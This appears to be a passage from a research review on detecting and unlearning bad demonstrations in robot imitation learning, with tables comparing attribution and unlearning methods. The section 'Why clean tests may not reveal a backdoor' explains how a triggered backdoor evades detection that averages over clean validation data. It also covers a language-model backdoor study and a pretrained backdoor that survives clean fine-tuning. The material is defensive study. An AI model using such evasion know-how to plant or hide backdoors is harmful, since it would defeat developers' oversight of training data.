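| Task | Failed demonstrations | QoQ accuracy | Best other method's accuracy | Policy success with QoQ | Policy success with best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into bin (simulated) | 100 of 200 | 99.4% | 67.8% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
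| Grasping a banana (real) | 40 of 100 | 83.6% | 67.3% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Half the demonstrations in the can task were wrong, so there was no correct majority. R-MaxEnt and BED cannot identify the correct half in that situation, but QoQ could with ten trusted examples.

The researchers helped QoQ, however, by giving it the number of successful demonstrations. They also removed the reaching movement from the validation set for the can task, because the robot reached for the can in the same way in successful and failed demonstrations. Someone cleaning an unfamiliar dataset may not know where the failures begin. Like BED, QoQ keeps or drops whole demonstrations.

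QoQ can also use test runs. In a cabinet-opening task, the initial policy succeeded in 5 of 20 runs. Lee and colleagues scored the training data by its similarity to the successful runs minus its similarity to the failed ones. They then trained a policy on 100 of the 150 demonstrations, and it succeeded more often than the initial policy.

### Why clean tests may not reveal a backdoor

CUPID and QoQ measure a demonstration's effect in the situations the curator tests. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the test runs or the validation set, these methods have no bad outcome to trace back to the poisoned data.

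In the car-racing backdoor, an attacker marks frames in which the driver rightly accelerates. Suppose a simple policy uses three weights to decide whether to accelerate: one for open road, one for the blind corner and one for the mark. The scaled gradient is (1, 0, 0) for an ordinary open-road frame and (0.71, 0, 0.71) for a marked one. Compared with a clean validation frame from open road, the ordinary frame scores 1 and the marked frame scores 0.71. The lower score is a small clue, but QoQ averages over whole demonstrations, so marking 2.31% of a recording's frames lowers its average by only 0.7%.

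Suppose a test run includes the mark at the blind corner and the car wrongly accelerates. The gradient there is (0, 0.71, 0.71). Its dot product is 0.5 with the marked training frame and 0 with the ordinary one. Subtracting similarity to failed runs would therefore penalise exactly the poisoned frames.

Bookshelf supports this reasoning. The white background worked like an accidental trigger, and CUPID identified the responsible demonstrations because the test runs used the same background. With a different background, the policy might not have failed, leaving no fault to trace. Neither Agia and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested a planted backdoor, so how their methods would handle one is an inference. QoQ should more easily reject poisoned demonstrations with false actions, such as an arm that freezes, because they resemble nothing in a good validation set.

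The nearest direct test in control is *IF-CPS*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026). They added faulty demonstrations to six simulated control tasks, at rates of 5% to 20%, and adapted influence functions to trace violations of safety limits. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Task and share of faulty demonstrations | Standard influence function | IF-CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
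| Heating and ventilation, 10% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| CartPole, 10% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| CartPole, 5% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| LunarLander, 10% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

IF-CPS did better than the standard version in 18 of 24 comparisons, but the results varied a lot, and each is an average of only three runs. The standard version's score of 0.07 is far worse than chance, so a curator who relied on it would have removed mostly good demonstrations. The method also starts from a known failure, which a developer with an undiscovered backdoor does not have.

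*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used real backdoor data to test several attribution methods on a language model that answered science questions. One was TracIn, from which QoQ takes its simplified formula. TracIn's AUC for finding the backdoor examples was 0.79 when the researchers scored the model's whole response and 0.52 when they scored only its explanation. Even when they scored the whole response, only 24% of the highest-scoring tenth of the data were backdoor examples. How well the method finds poisoned data therefore depends on which behaviour the curator measures.

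A backdoor might also come from the pretrained model. Fu and colleagues tested their defence on one such attack, INFUSE, which persists after a user adapts the model with clean data. Curating the user's dataset can't remove this backdoor, because no demonstration in that dataset caused it.

### Removing bad demonstrations after training

The obvious remedy for bad demonstrations is to retrain without them, but retraining large models takes a lot of compute. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to edit the trained policy instead, which they call *unlearning*. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot arm that had to place a cup. In 30 of the 130 demonstrations, the arm consistently released the cup in the wrong place and knocked over the target.

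They compared retraining with three methods that need less computation. *Redirection* edits the policy where the bad demonstrations depart from the good ones, using actions from similar good demonstrations. *Gradient ascent* trains the policy to fit the bad demonstrations less well. *Fine-tuning* continues training on the good demonstrations. The table shows successes in 20 trials for ACT, a policy trained from scratch, and π0.5, a large pretrained model.

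| Policy | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 | 2 |
| Retrained without the bad 30 | 20 | 19 |
| Redirection | 18 | 17 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |

In the first row, good demonstrations outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one, yet both policies usually failed, so a correct majority isn't always enough. For π0.5, the release angle averaged 11.3 degrees before retraining and 15.1 after. It varied no more from trial to trial before retraining than after, which means the robot had learned a consistently wrong aim. The good demonstrations may have failed to prevent this because a release point partway between the right and wrong places can still knock the target over.

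Redirection largely repaired the behaviour but left evidence of the bad demonstrations in the policy. Li and colleagues tested whether the edited policy still predicted the removed demonstrations better than similar ones it was never trained on. For ACT, the test separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.000), as it had before the edit. Retrained policies averaged 0.639. The bad demonstrations differed from good ones in only 8.6% of their frames, and redirection had little effect on the rest.

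None of the edited policies matched the retrained ones in both behaviour and evidence. Successful trials can't show that a policy is free of the fault, because the fault depended on where the cup started. The contaminated π0.5 policy showed no fault at the two starting positions where it succeeded. Li and colleagues didn't test backdoors.

Redirection also requires a point where good and bad demonstrations diverge. In a simulated task where the robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, 80 of 286 demonstrations were mirror images that aimed for the wrong side. These were wrong throughout, so only 3.65% of their frames were suitable for editing, and Li and colleagues ruled the method out. Policies trained without the mirrored demonstrations succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for policies trained with them.

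Random noise was easier to undo. When the bad demonstrations contained only zero-mean noise in the actions, plain fine-tuning on good data worked best. This further supports treating random and consistent errors as different problems.

All these methods require a list of the demonstrations to remove. In another simulated test, Li and colleagues used a score based on the policy's loss to rank demonstrations by how suspicious they were. When they had constructed the 60 bad demonstrations themselves, the 60 ranked most suspicious were exactly those 60. When the bad demonstrations came from less skilled human operators, only 43% of the top 60 were actually bad.
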